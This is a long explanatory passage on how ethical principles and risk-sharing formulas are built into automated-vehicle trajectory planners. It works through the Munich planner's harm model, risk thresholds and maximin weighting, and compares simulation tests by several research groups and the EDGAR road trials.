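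Leaving out a term also requires software with separate terms. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) discusses the company Wayve, whose neural networks learn to drive directly from sensor data such as camera images. Such a network doesn't necessarily contain an explicit weight for a cyclist's risk that somebody could adjust. Gros and colleagues recommend combining learned software with explicit formulas for its goals. A separate program could also check the trajectories the network proposes and reject any that come too close to the car in front, since responsibility-sensitive safety doesn't depend on how a car chooses its actions. Such checks suit constraints and thresholds better than weights, because a program that receives only one trajectory can't compare it with alternatives that might be fairer.

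### The German rules as code

The German commission's rules need almost all of these forms.

| The commission's rule | Form that fits best | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2: less harm than human drivers | A test of the whole fleet, outside the planner | Guidance on single trajectories and on who bears the remaining harm |
| 5: prevent dilemmas from arising | A cost for risk, including the risk to people the car can't yet see | "As little risk as possible" becomes a price for delay |
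| 7: people before animals and property | A strict priority above a threshold | Protection from smaller risks, and from indirect injuries such as those a power cut might cause |
| 8: no standard answer to genuine dilemmas | None; the nearest is a default such as braking | Judgment of the particular case |
| 9: no distinction by personal features | Leaving them out of the harm model | Accuracy for people who are more easily injured |
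| 9: no offsetting or sacrifice of non-involved people | A constraint against steering towards people who were safe | The possible exception for people already in danger |
| 9: reducing injuries may be justifiable | A cost for total risk | The condition that everyone benefits "in equal measure" |

Rule 2 can't be a constraint on a trajectory because the planner has no information about what a human driver would have done in the same place. A fleet can also pass the test even if some of its trajectories are more dangerous than a careful person's would be.

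Rule 5 is easier to program. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) controlled a car's speed according to the software's estimate of how likely a pedestrian was to cross. She used a partially observable Markov decision process, the kind of model that Roff describes, and tested her algorithms in an experimental vehicle on a closed course.

To comply with rule 8, an engineer might try writing no code for dilemmas, but the planner would still output something. A cost function written for ordinary driving will also rank two fatal trajectories, perhaps by comfort or fuel use. If every trajectory breaks a hard constraint and the solver finds no solution, the car will continue with its last plan or carry out an emergency manoeuvre that engineers chose earlier. Picking at random is also a standard answer. Braking by default, as Hölzer recommends, at least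 lets people see the rule and argue about it in advance.

The commission left the ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries in tension, but a programmer has to choose how to resolve it. If the ban is a constraint and the number of injuries is a cost, the planner always follows the ban, because it applies constraints first. If both are costs, the planner will break the ban when doing so prevents enough injuries. The text of rule 9 supports either choice.

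### Who should do the translating?

In a 2025 article, *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, Not to Humans*, Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair argue that regulators should make such choices. They apply German and European law to three traffic scenarios and find the rules too vague to meaningfully guide or limit what a vehicle does. Lawmakers wrote the rules for human readers, who can interpret abstract terms, but a planner needs numbers and logical conditions. The rules also hardly account for the vehicle's imprecise perception and probabilistic predictions. If regulators don't translate the rules into a form a planner can use, manufacturers will have to. Sütfeld and his co-authors think private companies shouldn't make ethical decisions that affect everyone's safety.

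The German Act requires that human life have the highest priority, which supports their case. With 100 points per unit of risk, a car would kill someone to save property worth more than €100,000, which surely breaks the law. A million points would raise that threshold to €1 billion. A court might accept that as priority in practice, or it might insist on a strict order, and a programmer can't tell which from the wording of the Act.

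Some engineers have asked for the same thing. Censi and colleagues wrote that priorities about safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, and that manufacturers could settle the rest. Companies might benefit too, since a manufacturer that followed an official number would be harder to blame after a crash.

However, a detailed rule, such as a legal following distance based on today's sensors and brakes, could hold back better technology. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, notes that Paulo and Kirchmair want regulation to be precise but also to leave room for better technical solutions. He adds that nobody has yet found the exact definition of ethically acceptable behaviour that thorough testing would require. The UN's conditions for evasive manoeuvres are closer to code than the German Act is, but a programmer still has to work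 out how to measure whether swerving is "at least as safe" as braking.

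## How does a planner that shares out risk work, step by step?

The planner by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023, combines several of these forms. A cost function shares out risk, a threshold limits how much of it anyone should face, and the model of harm leaves out age and gender. Geisslinger and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The planner generates many trajectories and calculates each road user's risk under each of them.
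2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity.
3. It calculates a cost for every trajectory at the best level that contains any.
4. It selects the trajectory with the lowest cost. The car follows it for a tenth of a second, and then the planner starts again.

The code is public, and TUMFTM explains how to change the settings and watch the planner run on a traffic scene. Geisslinger gives the fullest account of the method in his thesis.

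### Generating the trajectories

The planner starts from a reference path, which follows the centres of the lanes to the destination and ignores other traffic. It then generates trajectories that end at different sideways distances from this path and at different speeds. Five positions and seven speeds, for example, would give 35 trajectories. Each is a smooth curve that minimises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

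Geisslinger chose this method over solving directly for the best trajectory because it doesn't restrict the form of the cost function. It also makes the planner easier to inspect, since an engineer can find the check or cost that ruled out a trajectory. But the planner can only choose from the trajectories it has generated, so the car won't take the safest path if that path runs between two of them.

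Every trajectory lasts two seconds. Geisslinger tried longer ones and found no significant improvement to justify the extra computing time, but with one second the planner couldn't properly assess the risk of overtaking. A car often needs more than two seconds to overtake a cyclist, and in those cases the planner scores the start of the manoeuvre before it has any estimate of the risk at the end.

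### How likely is a collision?

The planner needs the probability that the car will hit each road user it has detected. A neural network forecasts each road user's movement using up to two seconds of that road user's past positions, the past positions of others nearby, and a map of the road. For every tenth of a second ahead, it outputs the most likely position and a measure of how far off that position might be. Together, these give a range of possible positions, with the highest probability at the center and lower probabilities farther out. To get the probability of a collision, the planner adds up the probability over the area the car's body would cover.

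Geisslinger points out that these clouds can spread past the edges of the road. Some of the probability then falls where no vehicle could be, such as inside a building. This leaves too little probability on the road, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision.

The planner also doesn't account for errors in detecting and locating people. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van has no cloud, so the planner calculates no risk to her, and neither the threshold nor the cost function makes the car slow down for her.

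The probability changes from moment to moment, but the planner needs one risk per person for each trajectory, so it uses the highest. If a cyclist's risk is 0.001 as the car approaches, 0.003 alongside her and 0.002 as it pulls in, the planner records 0.003. Adding the three figures would give 0.006, which is too high if they mostly describe the same possible collision. The true risk lies between 0.003 and 0.006, so the planner's figure is the lowest possible value.

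### How bad would it be?

The harm model starts with how suddenly a crash would change a person's speed. If A and B collide, A's speed changes by

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed before the crash and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one relative to the other. The fraction is A's share of the change, which grows with B's mass.

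Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian. The pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500/1,575 × 10, or about 9.5 m/s. The car's speed changes by 75/1,575 × 10, or about 0.5 m/s, which its passengers might barely feel.

If a 15,000 kg truck hit the same car at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the car's speed would change by 9.1 m/s, almost as much as the pedestrian's. But the people inside have a car body around them, so Geisslinger and colleagues use separate curves for protected and unprotected road users. Both have the form

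H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

This is a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off just below 1. The researchers fitted c₀, c₁ and c_area to crash records from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. For people in vehicles, c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit.

H is the probability that the person suffers an injury of level 3 (serious) or higher on the six-level Abbreviated Injury Scale. The table applies the formula to the pedestrian, with invented values of c₀ = 4, c₁ = 0.4 and c_area = 0.

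| Speed of the car | Change in the pedestrian's speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 4.8 m/s | 0.11 |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 9.5 m/s | 0.45 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 19.0 m/s | 0.97 |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 28.6 m/s | 1.00 |

With these values, slowing from 10 to 5 m/s cuts the harm to about a quarter. Slowing from 30 to 20 m/s hardly changes it, because a serious injury is nearly certain at both speeds. The pedestrian would be more likely to survive at 20 m/s, but the model counts a serious injury and a death as equal harm. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they didn't want to decide in general whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. That is understandable, but as a result the planner barely distinguishes between two very fast collisions, even when one is more likely to be fatal.

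The crash records also made a collision on the driver's side look worse than the same collision on the other side, because there is always somebody in the driver's seat and often nobody beside it. A planner using the raw figures would have calculated slightly less harm from hitting other cars on the passenger's side. Geisslinger and colleagues removed this bias by making the model symmetrical.

### Four levels of validity

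Once every trajectory has its risks, the planner sorts them. From best to worst, Geisslinger and colleagues distinguish these levels:

- The trajectory is valid.
- It exceeds the maximum acceptable risk.
- It contains a collision.
- It is physically impossible, for example because the car can't turn that sharply.

The planner always selects a trajectory from the best level available. If at least one trajectory is valid, the car won't use one that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, however much time it would save. If none is valid, the planner moves down a level, so it always has a trajectory to select.

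The planner compares the risk to each road user with a maximum acceptable risk. For the occupants of its own car, it first combines the risks from all possible collisions. If the car drives between two others and each possible collision carries a risk of 0.0006 for everyone involved, the passenger's combined risk is 1 − 0.9994², or about 0.0012. Each neighbour's risk stays at 0.0006, because the planner only counts collisions with its own car. If the maximum acceptable risk is 0.001, the trajectory is invalid only because of the passenger's risk. The check can therefore protect a passenger when it wouldn't protect a neighbour in equal danger.

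### Overtaking a cyclist

A car with one passenger is behind a cyclist, and another car is coming the other way. The planner has three options and a maximum acceptable risk of 0.001. All the figures are invented, and each person has just one risk.

| Option | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Risk to oncoming driver | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 0.0002 | 0.0030 | 0 | No |
| Pass wide | 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 | No |
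| Stay behind | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0 | Yes |

Passing close exposes the cyclist to three times the maximum allowed risk. Passing wide protects her better, but it puts the passenger and the oncoming driver slightly over that limit. Both options exceed the limit, so the car stays behind her, and the planner doesn't need to weigh anything against the delay.

If the maximum were 0.002, passing wide would also be valid, and the planner would use the cost function to choose between the valid trajectories. The function adds up each one's costs for risk, comfort and mobility, where mobility means progress towards the destination. Passing wide has the higher risk cost, but the car would still overtake if staying behind lost enough time. The threshold therefore determines which risks the car may take to save time.

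Geisslinger demonstrates this with a simulated car behind a slow scooter. With no maximum acceptable risk, the planner chose to overtake. The penalty for going slowly grows as the car falls further below its target speed, so a risky manoeuvre scores increasingly well by comparison. With the maximum set at one in ten million, the same planner with the same weights kept the car behind the scooter, even though nobody had programmed a rule about overtaking or a minimum distance.

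That threshold is 10,000 times stricter than the invented one, and it needs to be, because a car that ran a risk of 0.001 in every two seconds of driving would seriously injure somebody about every 33 minutes on average. At one in ten million, the average would be one serious injury in over 5,000 hours. But a threshold of zero would stop the car from moving in traffic, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

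Geisslinger and colleagues say that society should agree on the maximum acceptable risk, and they don't propose a figure themselves. They argue that authorities already limit risk indirectly, for instance through speed limits. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), a follow-up from the Technical University of Munich, makes a first attempt to work out an acceptable level by comparing self-driving vehicles with other kinds of transport. It weighs risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines.

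Any such number also depends on how engineers measure risk. They could multiply probability by harm to get an average outcome, look at the worst outcome instead, or ignore severity and cap the probability of a collision. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) applies several common measures to a car near a pedestrian. The ranking of the car's trajectories changes with the measure and the threshold, so no trajectory is best in every case. A regulator who set a maximum acceptable risk would also have to prescribe the measure.

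### When nothing is valid

Now suppose a truck is so close behind that the car can't safely slow down to stay behind the cyclist. Both remaining trajectories exceed the maximum, so the planner has to choose between two invalid ones. At this level, it considers only the cost of risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues drop comfort and mobility here because ethics committees have called for safety to come first and because a car in this position may be about to crash. The table shows why this matters, but leaves out the responsibility principle and, for now, the maximin principle.

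| | Pass close | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.00107 | 0.00100 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.00200 | 0.00040 |
| Cost of risk with equal weights | 0.00307 | 0.00140 |

Passing wide lowers the average risk only slightly, but it shares the risk far more equally, so the car moves away from the cyclist. The costs of the two options differ by about 0.0017. If the planner had still been counting comfort and had added a penalty of 0.002 for the discomfort of passing wide, the car would have passed close, sparing its passenger a lurch but putting the cyclist at greater risk.

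The switch is abrupt, though. The planner treats a trajectory with a risk just under the maximum like any other valid one, even if it is the only one left, but ignores comfort and progress if every trajectory is just over. The planner also has no rule for staying as close to the maximum as possible. Below the top level, whether a trajectory exceeds the maximum by a tenth or by a factor of ten matters only through the weight the planner ordinarily gives to risk. An engineer who wanted the maximum to work as a right that each person has, even in an emergency, would need to add such a rule.

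### How the worst harm takes over

The maximin principle can reverse this result, because its term leaves out probability and is therefore much larger than the others. If a collision would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.6, the maximin term is 0.6, while her risk in the most dangerous option is only 0.003.

To shrink the term, Geisslinger and colleagues raise the harm to a power γ of at least 1:

M = (max Hᵢ)^γ

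γ has to be about 11 to bring 0.6 down to 0.003, since 0.6 to the power of 11 is about 0.0036. Geisslinger says he chose the exponent empirically, so that the maximin term is on average about as large as the others.

An average doesn't show how severe the worst harm could be. Suppose the worst harm is 0.6 if the car passes close, because it might hit the cyclist, and 0.8 if it passes wide, because it might crash head-on into the oncoming car. The table adds M to the costs of risk calculated above.

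| γ | M if the car passes close | M if it passes wide | Total if it passes close | Total if it passes wide | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.603 | 0.801 | Passes close |
| 11 | 0.0036 | 0.0859 | 0.0067 | 0.0873 | Passes close |
| 30 | 0.0000002 | 0.0012 | 0.0031 | 0.0026 | Passes wide |

With an exponent of 11, the term for the cyclist's injury is about the size of her risk, as intended. But the term for the head-on crash is still 0.086, far larger than any risk in the example, because the exponent shrinks large harms much less than moderate ones. A harm of 0.8 is only a third larger than one of 0.6, but its eleventh power is 24 times as large. The car therefore passes close to avoid a head-on crash with a probability of 0.0015 (a risk of 0.0012 divided by a harm of 0.8), even though this carries a probability of 0.005 of hitting the cyclist.

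The car passes wide only if the exponent is above about 29. At that exponent, a harm of 0.6 counts for practically nothing but a harm of 0.95 still counts for 0.21, so no single exponent suits both harms.

Engineers could multiply the harm by a small constant instead. Multiplying by 0.005 also turns 0.6 into 0.003, but it turns 0.8 into only 0.004. The totals are then about 0.0061 for passing close and 0.0054 for passing wide, so the car passes wide. Both methods shrink the cyclist's term by a similar amount, but they lead to different paths. Someone who believes the worst-off deserve priority has no obvious reason to prefer either method. This seems a more serious weakness than the choice of weights, because people debating the weights in public would at least know what they were debating.

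### Kirchmair and Paulo's objection

Kirchmair and Paulo, who later defended trolley cases in their book, published a comment on the planner in 2023. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), their main objection is that some of the principles have been taken out of context and may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

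The principles can conflict. In the overtaking example, the total-risk and equality principles favour passing wide, while maximin favours passing close. In Geisslinger's simulations, the different principles mostly led to similar trajectories, but in some scenarios the trajectories were more than ten metres apart after two seconds.

Conflict between the principles isn't in itself a reason to reject the planner, since one principle would be enough if they never disagreed. But it is doubtful that the weighted sum resolves their disagreements in a way that somebody could defend when the result depends on an exponent chosen to make the numbers similar in size.

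The criticism about context seems fair for maximin, even if Kirchmair and Paulo had another principle in mind. Rawls proposed maximin for the basic rules of a society, and by the worst-off he meant the people whose lives as a whole go worst under those rules. In the planner, the worst-off person is whoever would suffer the worst injury in a collision within the next two seconds. She might be a wealthy driver who is almost certain to get home safely, so an argument for protecting the poor from bad institutions doesn't automatically apply to her.

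Geisslinger and his co-authors don't seem to have published a direct reply. In his thesis, Geisslinger takes a modest view of what the planner is for. Philosophers tend to look for final and consistent answers, he writes, while engineers try to improve on what exists, and he offers the planner as a first suggestion. He also explains why he left out other principles he had found in the literature:

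- **Egoism and altruism.** Protecting only one's own passengers, or only everyone else, requires knowing who is who. Rawls's veil of ignorance hides exactly that.
- **Consent in advance.** Nobody can ask everyone on the road for permission ten times a second. People could at most agree to the principles beforehand.
- **Randomness.** A lottery is easy to program and in one sense fair, but the car would sometimes pass over the trajectory with the lowest cost, which might be even harder to justify.

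The case against lotteries isn't entirely convincing. A trajectory is "best" only according to the cost function, and when two people have equally strong claims, the function may favor one of them by a margin smaller than the error in the forecasts. A lottery like Kauppinen's would divide the danger between them, while a planner that always selects the lowest cost would put all of it on one person.

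Two of the planner's designers have since worked on making ethical requirements more precise. In *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024) aim to translate requirements from research and existing standards into specifications for vehicle software, and they list value-laden terms that still need a technical definition.

### Whose estimate of the risk?

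Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner estimates every risk from its own car's point of view. They think it should also estimate how the situation looks to others. In their example, a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and cuts in ahead of it. The manoeuvre may be safe according to the car's forecasts, but the people in the slower vehicle didn't see the car approaching.

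They mention two ways in which risk can differ between the people involved in a possible collision, one of which is that the same crash can be much worse for one side. They say that the Munich planner doesn't account for this, but that claim seems to conflict with the planner's harm model, in which the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s.

Their point about uncertainty is stronger. The car may have a clear view of a driver who doesn't know it is there. She is then more likely to steer into its path, and less likely to brake in time if it cuts in. Because this raises the probability of a collision for both of them, the planner could solve part of the problem by forecasting her behaviour better, without giving each side a separate probability. A better forecast wouldn't account for her alarm at a car suddenly appearing in front of her, which the Munich planner doesn't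 count as harm.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that can minimise the car's own risk, the risk as others would estimate it, or the average of the two. The planner needs a value for how uncertain each driver is about what the car will do next. Models that could supply this value are still at an early stage, so the researchers set it by hand to low, moderate or high. In one simulated merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap at the low setting but slowed down and waited for a larger gap at the other two.

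## Do these planners share risk more fairly when tested?

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in simulation against a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. All three drove through the same 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes for testing motion planners. Some scenarios are recordings of real traffic, and researchers designed others by hand to be dangerous. They include city streets, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. The ethical planner gave equal weight to total risk, equality and maximin, and did not use the responsibility principle.

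### Lower risks, similar injuries

Most risks were close to zero under every planner, so Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for every group compared with the standard planner. The vehicle's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner put other people at significantly less risk, especially vulnerable road users. Vulnerable road users still faced higher risks than the vehicle's occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

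The highest risks matter most in any one scene, but comparing only those leaves out the thousands of small ones. Suppose a planner cuts each of the 100 highest risks by 0.01 but adds 0.0001 to each of 20,000 ordinary ones. The cuts add up to 1 and the increases to 2, so total risk rises even though the comparison of the highest risks shows an improvement.

Geisslinger and colleagues also added up the harm in all the simulated crashes. By this measure, the advantage for vulnerable road users largely disappeared, with the ethical and selfish planners causing them similar amounts of harm. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

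Suppose that in 17 scenes exactly one of the two planners hits a pedestrian or cyclist, the selfish planner in 10 and the ethical planner in 7. If the planners were equally safe, a split at least this good for the ethical planner would still occur by chance about 31% of the time. More simulations would show whether the difference is real. But if the ethical planner misjudges which manoeuvres are dangerous, more simulations would only confirm that lower calculated risks don't prevent injuries.

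The simulated traffic also followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car. This can make a cautious planner look worse than it is, because when the car brakes for a cyclist, the vehicle behind will drive into it. It can also make an aggressive planner look safer than it is, because other vehicles never swerve to avoid the car and hit something else.

The ethical planner was able to protect others while adding so little risk for its own passengers probably in part because a possible collision is equally probable for everyone involved. If a crash would do a harm of 0.4 to a cyclist and 0.02 to a passenger, halving its probability halves both their risks, but the cyclist still bears 20 times the passenger's risk. To change their shares, the car has to drive at a different speed or move the danger to somebody else.

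### Risk from the other driver's point of view

In February 2026, Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the three costs that their planner can minimise. The egoistic cost is the car's own risk, the altruistic cost is the risk to others as those others would estimate it, and the collective cost is the average of the two.

The researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car. They multiplied the margin of error in a forecast of the car's movement by a factor below 1 for low uncertainty, 1 for moderate and above 1 for high.

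Every road user in a scene got the same factor, because some scenes contain more than 20 of them and testing every combination would have taken too much computing. The test therefore treated a driver looking straight at the car as no better informed than one with the car in her blind spot, even though that difference was one of the researchers' main reasons for considering other viewpoints.

The tests used 683 CommonRoad scenes: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on a US highway. Each scene ran once with the egoistic cost function, which ignores other people's uncertainty, and three times each with the altruistic and collective ones, for a total of 4,781 runs. In one left turn, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the altruistic and collective cars stopped to let it pass.

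Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The percentages alone don't show that this was a good trade, because an 8% rise in a large risk can outweigh a 20% fall in a small one. But the average of the two costs was no higher than under the egoistic planner at any level of uncertainty. That is better evidence, although the collective planner is designed to minimise this average.

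The altruistic planner did worst, putting its own car at much greater risk without consistently helping others much more than the collective planner did. The table shows its behaviour at T-junctions when other drivers were highly uncertain about the car. Distances to other road users are measured between the centres of the vehicles.

| Planner | Average distance travelled | Average distance to the closest road user |
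|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 52.3 m | 4.10 m |
| Collective | 52.0 m | 4.10 m |
| Altruistic | 46.4 m | 3.61 m |

The car designed to protect only others made less progress and ended up closer to them, perhaps because it often stopped to let them through and they then drove past it. As in the Munich test, the other traffic didn't react to the car, so nobody gave it more room when it waited.

The study is less informative about unequal injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues estimated severity from crash energy, and used the car's own speed for both viewpoints because switching speeds would have made the results hard to compare. Their percentages therefore mostly reflect differences in uncertainty, and give little idea of how much a cyclist would gain. The researchers expect a more suitable model to show larger differences between the viewpoints.

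### A planner that learns to limit risk

Engineers can also have a planner learn to drive through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a planner called EthicAR this way. It selects a target speed, a position across the road and how long to take to reach them. Conventional software then calculates a smooth path.

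EthicAR earns rewards for making progress, keeping to a desired speed and reaching its destination. It loses points for jerky driving, leaving the road or crashing, with a larger penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist than for hitting a vehicle. Li and Okhrin keep risk separate from these rewards. They calculate an ethical cost from the Munich formula, with equal weights for total risk, equality and maximin, and set a limit on it. Training then tries to maximise

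reward − λ × (cost − limit)

Here λ is the weight given to risk. It rises while risk is above the limit and falls when risk is below it. Engineers therefore choose how much risk to allow, and training adjusts λ to meet that limit.

The limit applies to the expected total cost over time, so a planner can stay within it and still occasionally attempt a dangerous manoeuvre if the rest of its driving is safe enough. The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk is stricter in this respect because it applies to every trajectory.

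Risk was nearly always close to zero during training, with occasional spikes, so the software had few dangerous moments to learn from. Li and Okhrin dealt with this by storing past moments and replaying most often the ones where the software had badly misjudged the reward or the cost.

EthicAR was trained for 1.5 million time steps on 1,300 scenes that Waymo, a self-driving car company, had recorded in six US cities. It was then tested on 75 scenes not used in training and compared with a selfish version that limited only the risk to its own car. The table gives average risks in the test scenes.

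| Cost limit | Risk to others, ethical | Risk to others, selfish | Own risk, ethical | Own risk, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.099 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.157 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.025 |

A standard planner that gave no weight to risk did far worse, with an average risk of 0.398 to others and 0.082 to itself. The ethical version put others at less risk than the selfish one did at all three limits, and itself at less risk at two of them. But the results varied a lot. At a limit of 0.6, the spread in the risk to others was about 0.07 either side of the average for both versions, much more than the difference between the two averages.

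Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving also protects the considerate car. That may be true, but some of the ethical version's advantage may come from an effectively stricter limit rather than from concern for others. Suppose the car's own risk is 0.03 and another driver's is 0.07. The selfish cost is ten times the car's own risk, or 0.3. The ethical cost weights the average risk of 0.05 and the difference of 0.04 by 3.33 each, which also comes to 0.3, and then adds the maximin term. The ethical version would therefore have to drive more carefully to get under the same limit.

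Li and Okhrin also trained two simplified versions of EthicAR, one without memory of earlier moments in a scene and one that didn't replay dangerous moments more often than other moments. In five of the six comparisons between these versions' ethical and selfish modes, the ethical mode left other people at more risk. Without memory and with a limit of 0.6, for example, the risk to others was 0.213 in the ethical mode and 0.158 in the selfish mode. Both versions used the same ethical formula as the full version. Li and Okhrin attribute the result to ineffective training, which seems right, so an inspector can't judge a learned planner by reading the formula its engineers gave it.

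In one scene that Li and Okhrin describe in detail, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy traffic in the other lane. The standard planner and both simplified versions tried risky overtaking, but the full version stayed behind the cyclist. In another scene, a car turning right failed to give way. The standard planner and the version without the special replay crashed into it, while the full version gave up its right of way.

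These results assume that the car detects its surroundings perfectly. Even then, the software receives information about only the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists. At a crowded crossing, a fifth pedestrian doesn't affect what the software does until one of the nearer four moves away.

### Scoring a trajectory by people's reasons

The July 2025 framework by Suryana and colleagues scores trajectories that another planner has produced. It doesn't calculate collision probabilities. It belongs to a line of work on "meaningful human control", the idea that a machine's behaviour should respond to the reasons of the people it affects.

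The formulas help explain why passing close to the cyclist scored better than staying behind her. The cyclist's score falls by about 18% for each metre the car is too close, and by the same percentage for each second it follows her too long. The framework averages the score over the whole trajectory, so a brief danger has little effect on the result.

For example, if a car on a ten-second trajectory passes so close that the cyclist's score drops to 0.6 for one second and is otherwise 1, her average is 0.96. If the car instead stays behind her for ten seconds after her patience has run out, her average is about 0.43, even if we ignore how close the car is. The driver's score also falls with time spent behind the cyclist, so following lowers both scores. The Munich planner would treat the close pass very differently, because it records the highest risk at any moment.

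Suryana and colleagues also varied the weights given to the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, and small changes altered which trajectory ranked first. They don't recommend the illegal overtaking manoeuvre, and they list the equal weights as a limitation. They suggest that an authority could use the framework to examine a vehicle's planned behaviour without access to the company's source code. That would be valuable, but the authority would first need a cyclist score that penalises dangerously close passes more heavily.

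### Can a planner fail its own test?

The word "fairer" meant something different in each test, and so did failure.

| Test | What counted as fairer | Could it have gone badly? |
|---|---|---|
| Geisslinger and colleagues | Lower high risks for vulnerable road users, at little cost to the vehicle | Yes, and the crash results were less favourable than the risks |
| Tolksdorf and colleagues | A better balance between the car's risk and other people's | Yes, and the altruistic planner did badly |
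| Li and Okhrin | Less average risk to others | Yes, and the simplified versions mostly did worse in ethical mode |
| Suryana and colleagues | A high score for all three parties' reasons together | Hardly, since the score itself defines success |

None of the tests followed the same people through many journeys, so they can't show whether someone who mostly cycles gets enough in return for the risks she bears, as Hansson's idea of a fair system requires.

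A planner can fail a test that uses its own risk model, because minimising risk over the next two seconds doesn't guarantee low risk over a whole journey, and because training can go wrong. But such a test can't reveal an error in the risk model itself. If the model assigns no risk to a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the planner drives past quickly and the test counts the manoeuvre as safe.

Li and Okhrin's formula has a gap of this kind. It sets the probability of a collision to zero if the outlines of the car and the other road user wouldn't overlap at their predicted positions. As printed, the formula therefore assigns no risk to a car that passes ten centimetres from a cyclist's predicted position, however uncertain the prediction is. EthicAR kept its distance in the cyclist scene anyway, but its low average risks don't show that it usually does so.

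Tolksdorf and colleagues found a similar problem in their own software. To save time, the software calculates the probability of a collision at a grid of points. If the forecast of a vehicle's position is very precise, all the probability can fall between the points, and the risk comes out as zero even when the vehicles collide. They fixed this by setting a minimum uncertainty for the forecast.

An error can also affect several studies at once, because all three groups that measured risk used the same neural network, developed in Munich, to forecast the movements of other vehicles. Tolksdorf and colleagues noticed that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was too confident, especially about the first moments, so they replaced it with a simple model in which a vehicle keeps its speed and rate of turn. An overconfident forecast can make a narrow gap look safe, and a test that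 relies on the same forecast will count driving into that gap as low risk.

This makes the crash results from 2023 more informative than the comparison of the 100 highest risks, though they are less favorable. A crash in the simulator happens whether or not the planner predicted it. The test still isn't fully independent, because the researchers calculated the injuries with the planner's own model of harm.

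A better check would compare forecasts with outcomes. If a planner gives each of 1,000 separate manoeuvres a 1% chance of a collision, about ten should end in one. This check is much harder for the tiny risks of ordinary driving. A car with a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision every two seconds would need about 55,000 hours of driving to have ten collisions. A hundred such cars driving day and night would take just over three weeks.

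### EDGAR on the road

The Munich researchers planned to move their software from simulation to street tests with TUM's research vehicle, EDGAR, according to *Autonomous driving* (2023), the university's announcement of the planner.

EDGAR has since driven on public roads, but the accounts of its best-known drives don't address how fairly it shares risk. In September 2024 it carried passengers around the Oktoberfest in Munich, through heavy traffic and among people who moved unpredictably. TÜV SÜD's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, a project report by a participating inspection company, describes software built on Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving. The software at times had to forecast the movements of more than 100 pedestrians in under a tenth of a second. Its planner looked for comfortable, collision-free trajectories, slowed the car in narrow places and braked along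 its path if somebody did something unexpected. If the car got stuck, a person in a control centre could help it or take over.

That is careful driving, and it might well protect pedestrians. But a planner that looks for a path without collisions doesn't have to weigh a cyclist's small risk against a passenger's, so the Oktoberfest drives aren't evidence about the Munich formula.

In 2026 EDGAR, which had a nationwide test permit, drove a route through Berlin three times while three teams of inspectors independently judged its behaviour. The TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, planned the drive to try out a new inspection method, and set it up as a mock application for approval to operate in a particular area. According to All About Industries' *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions* (2026), EDGAR drove safely and reliably but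 did not yet meet all the requirements for regular approval. In particular, it lacked a system for a human supervisor to monitor it and intervene.

Three runs are far too few to check a planner's estimates of rare collisions. But inspectors on board could measure how fast a car passes a cyclist and how much room it leaves, and neither measurement depends on the planner's own model of risk.

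## What do people want, and should their preferences set the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues gave total risk, equality and maximin equal weight in their simulations, but different weights would have made the car drive differently. Nobody can measure which weights are right, so one option is to ask the people who will bear the risks. Researchers have been doing this since about 2016, at first with questions about crashes in which someone is certain to die and later with questions about ordinary traffic.

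### A car for other people

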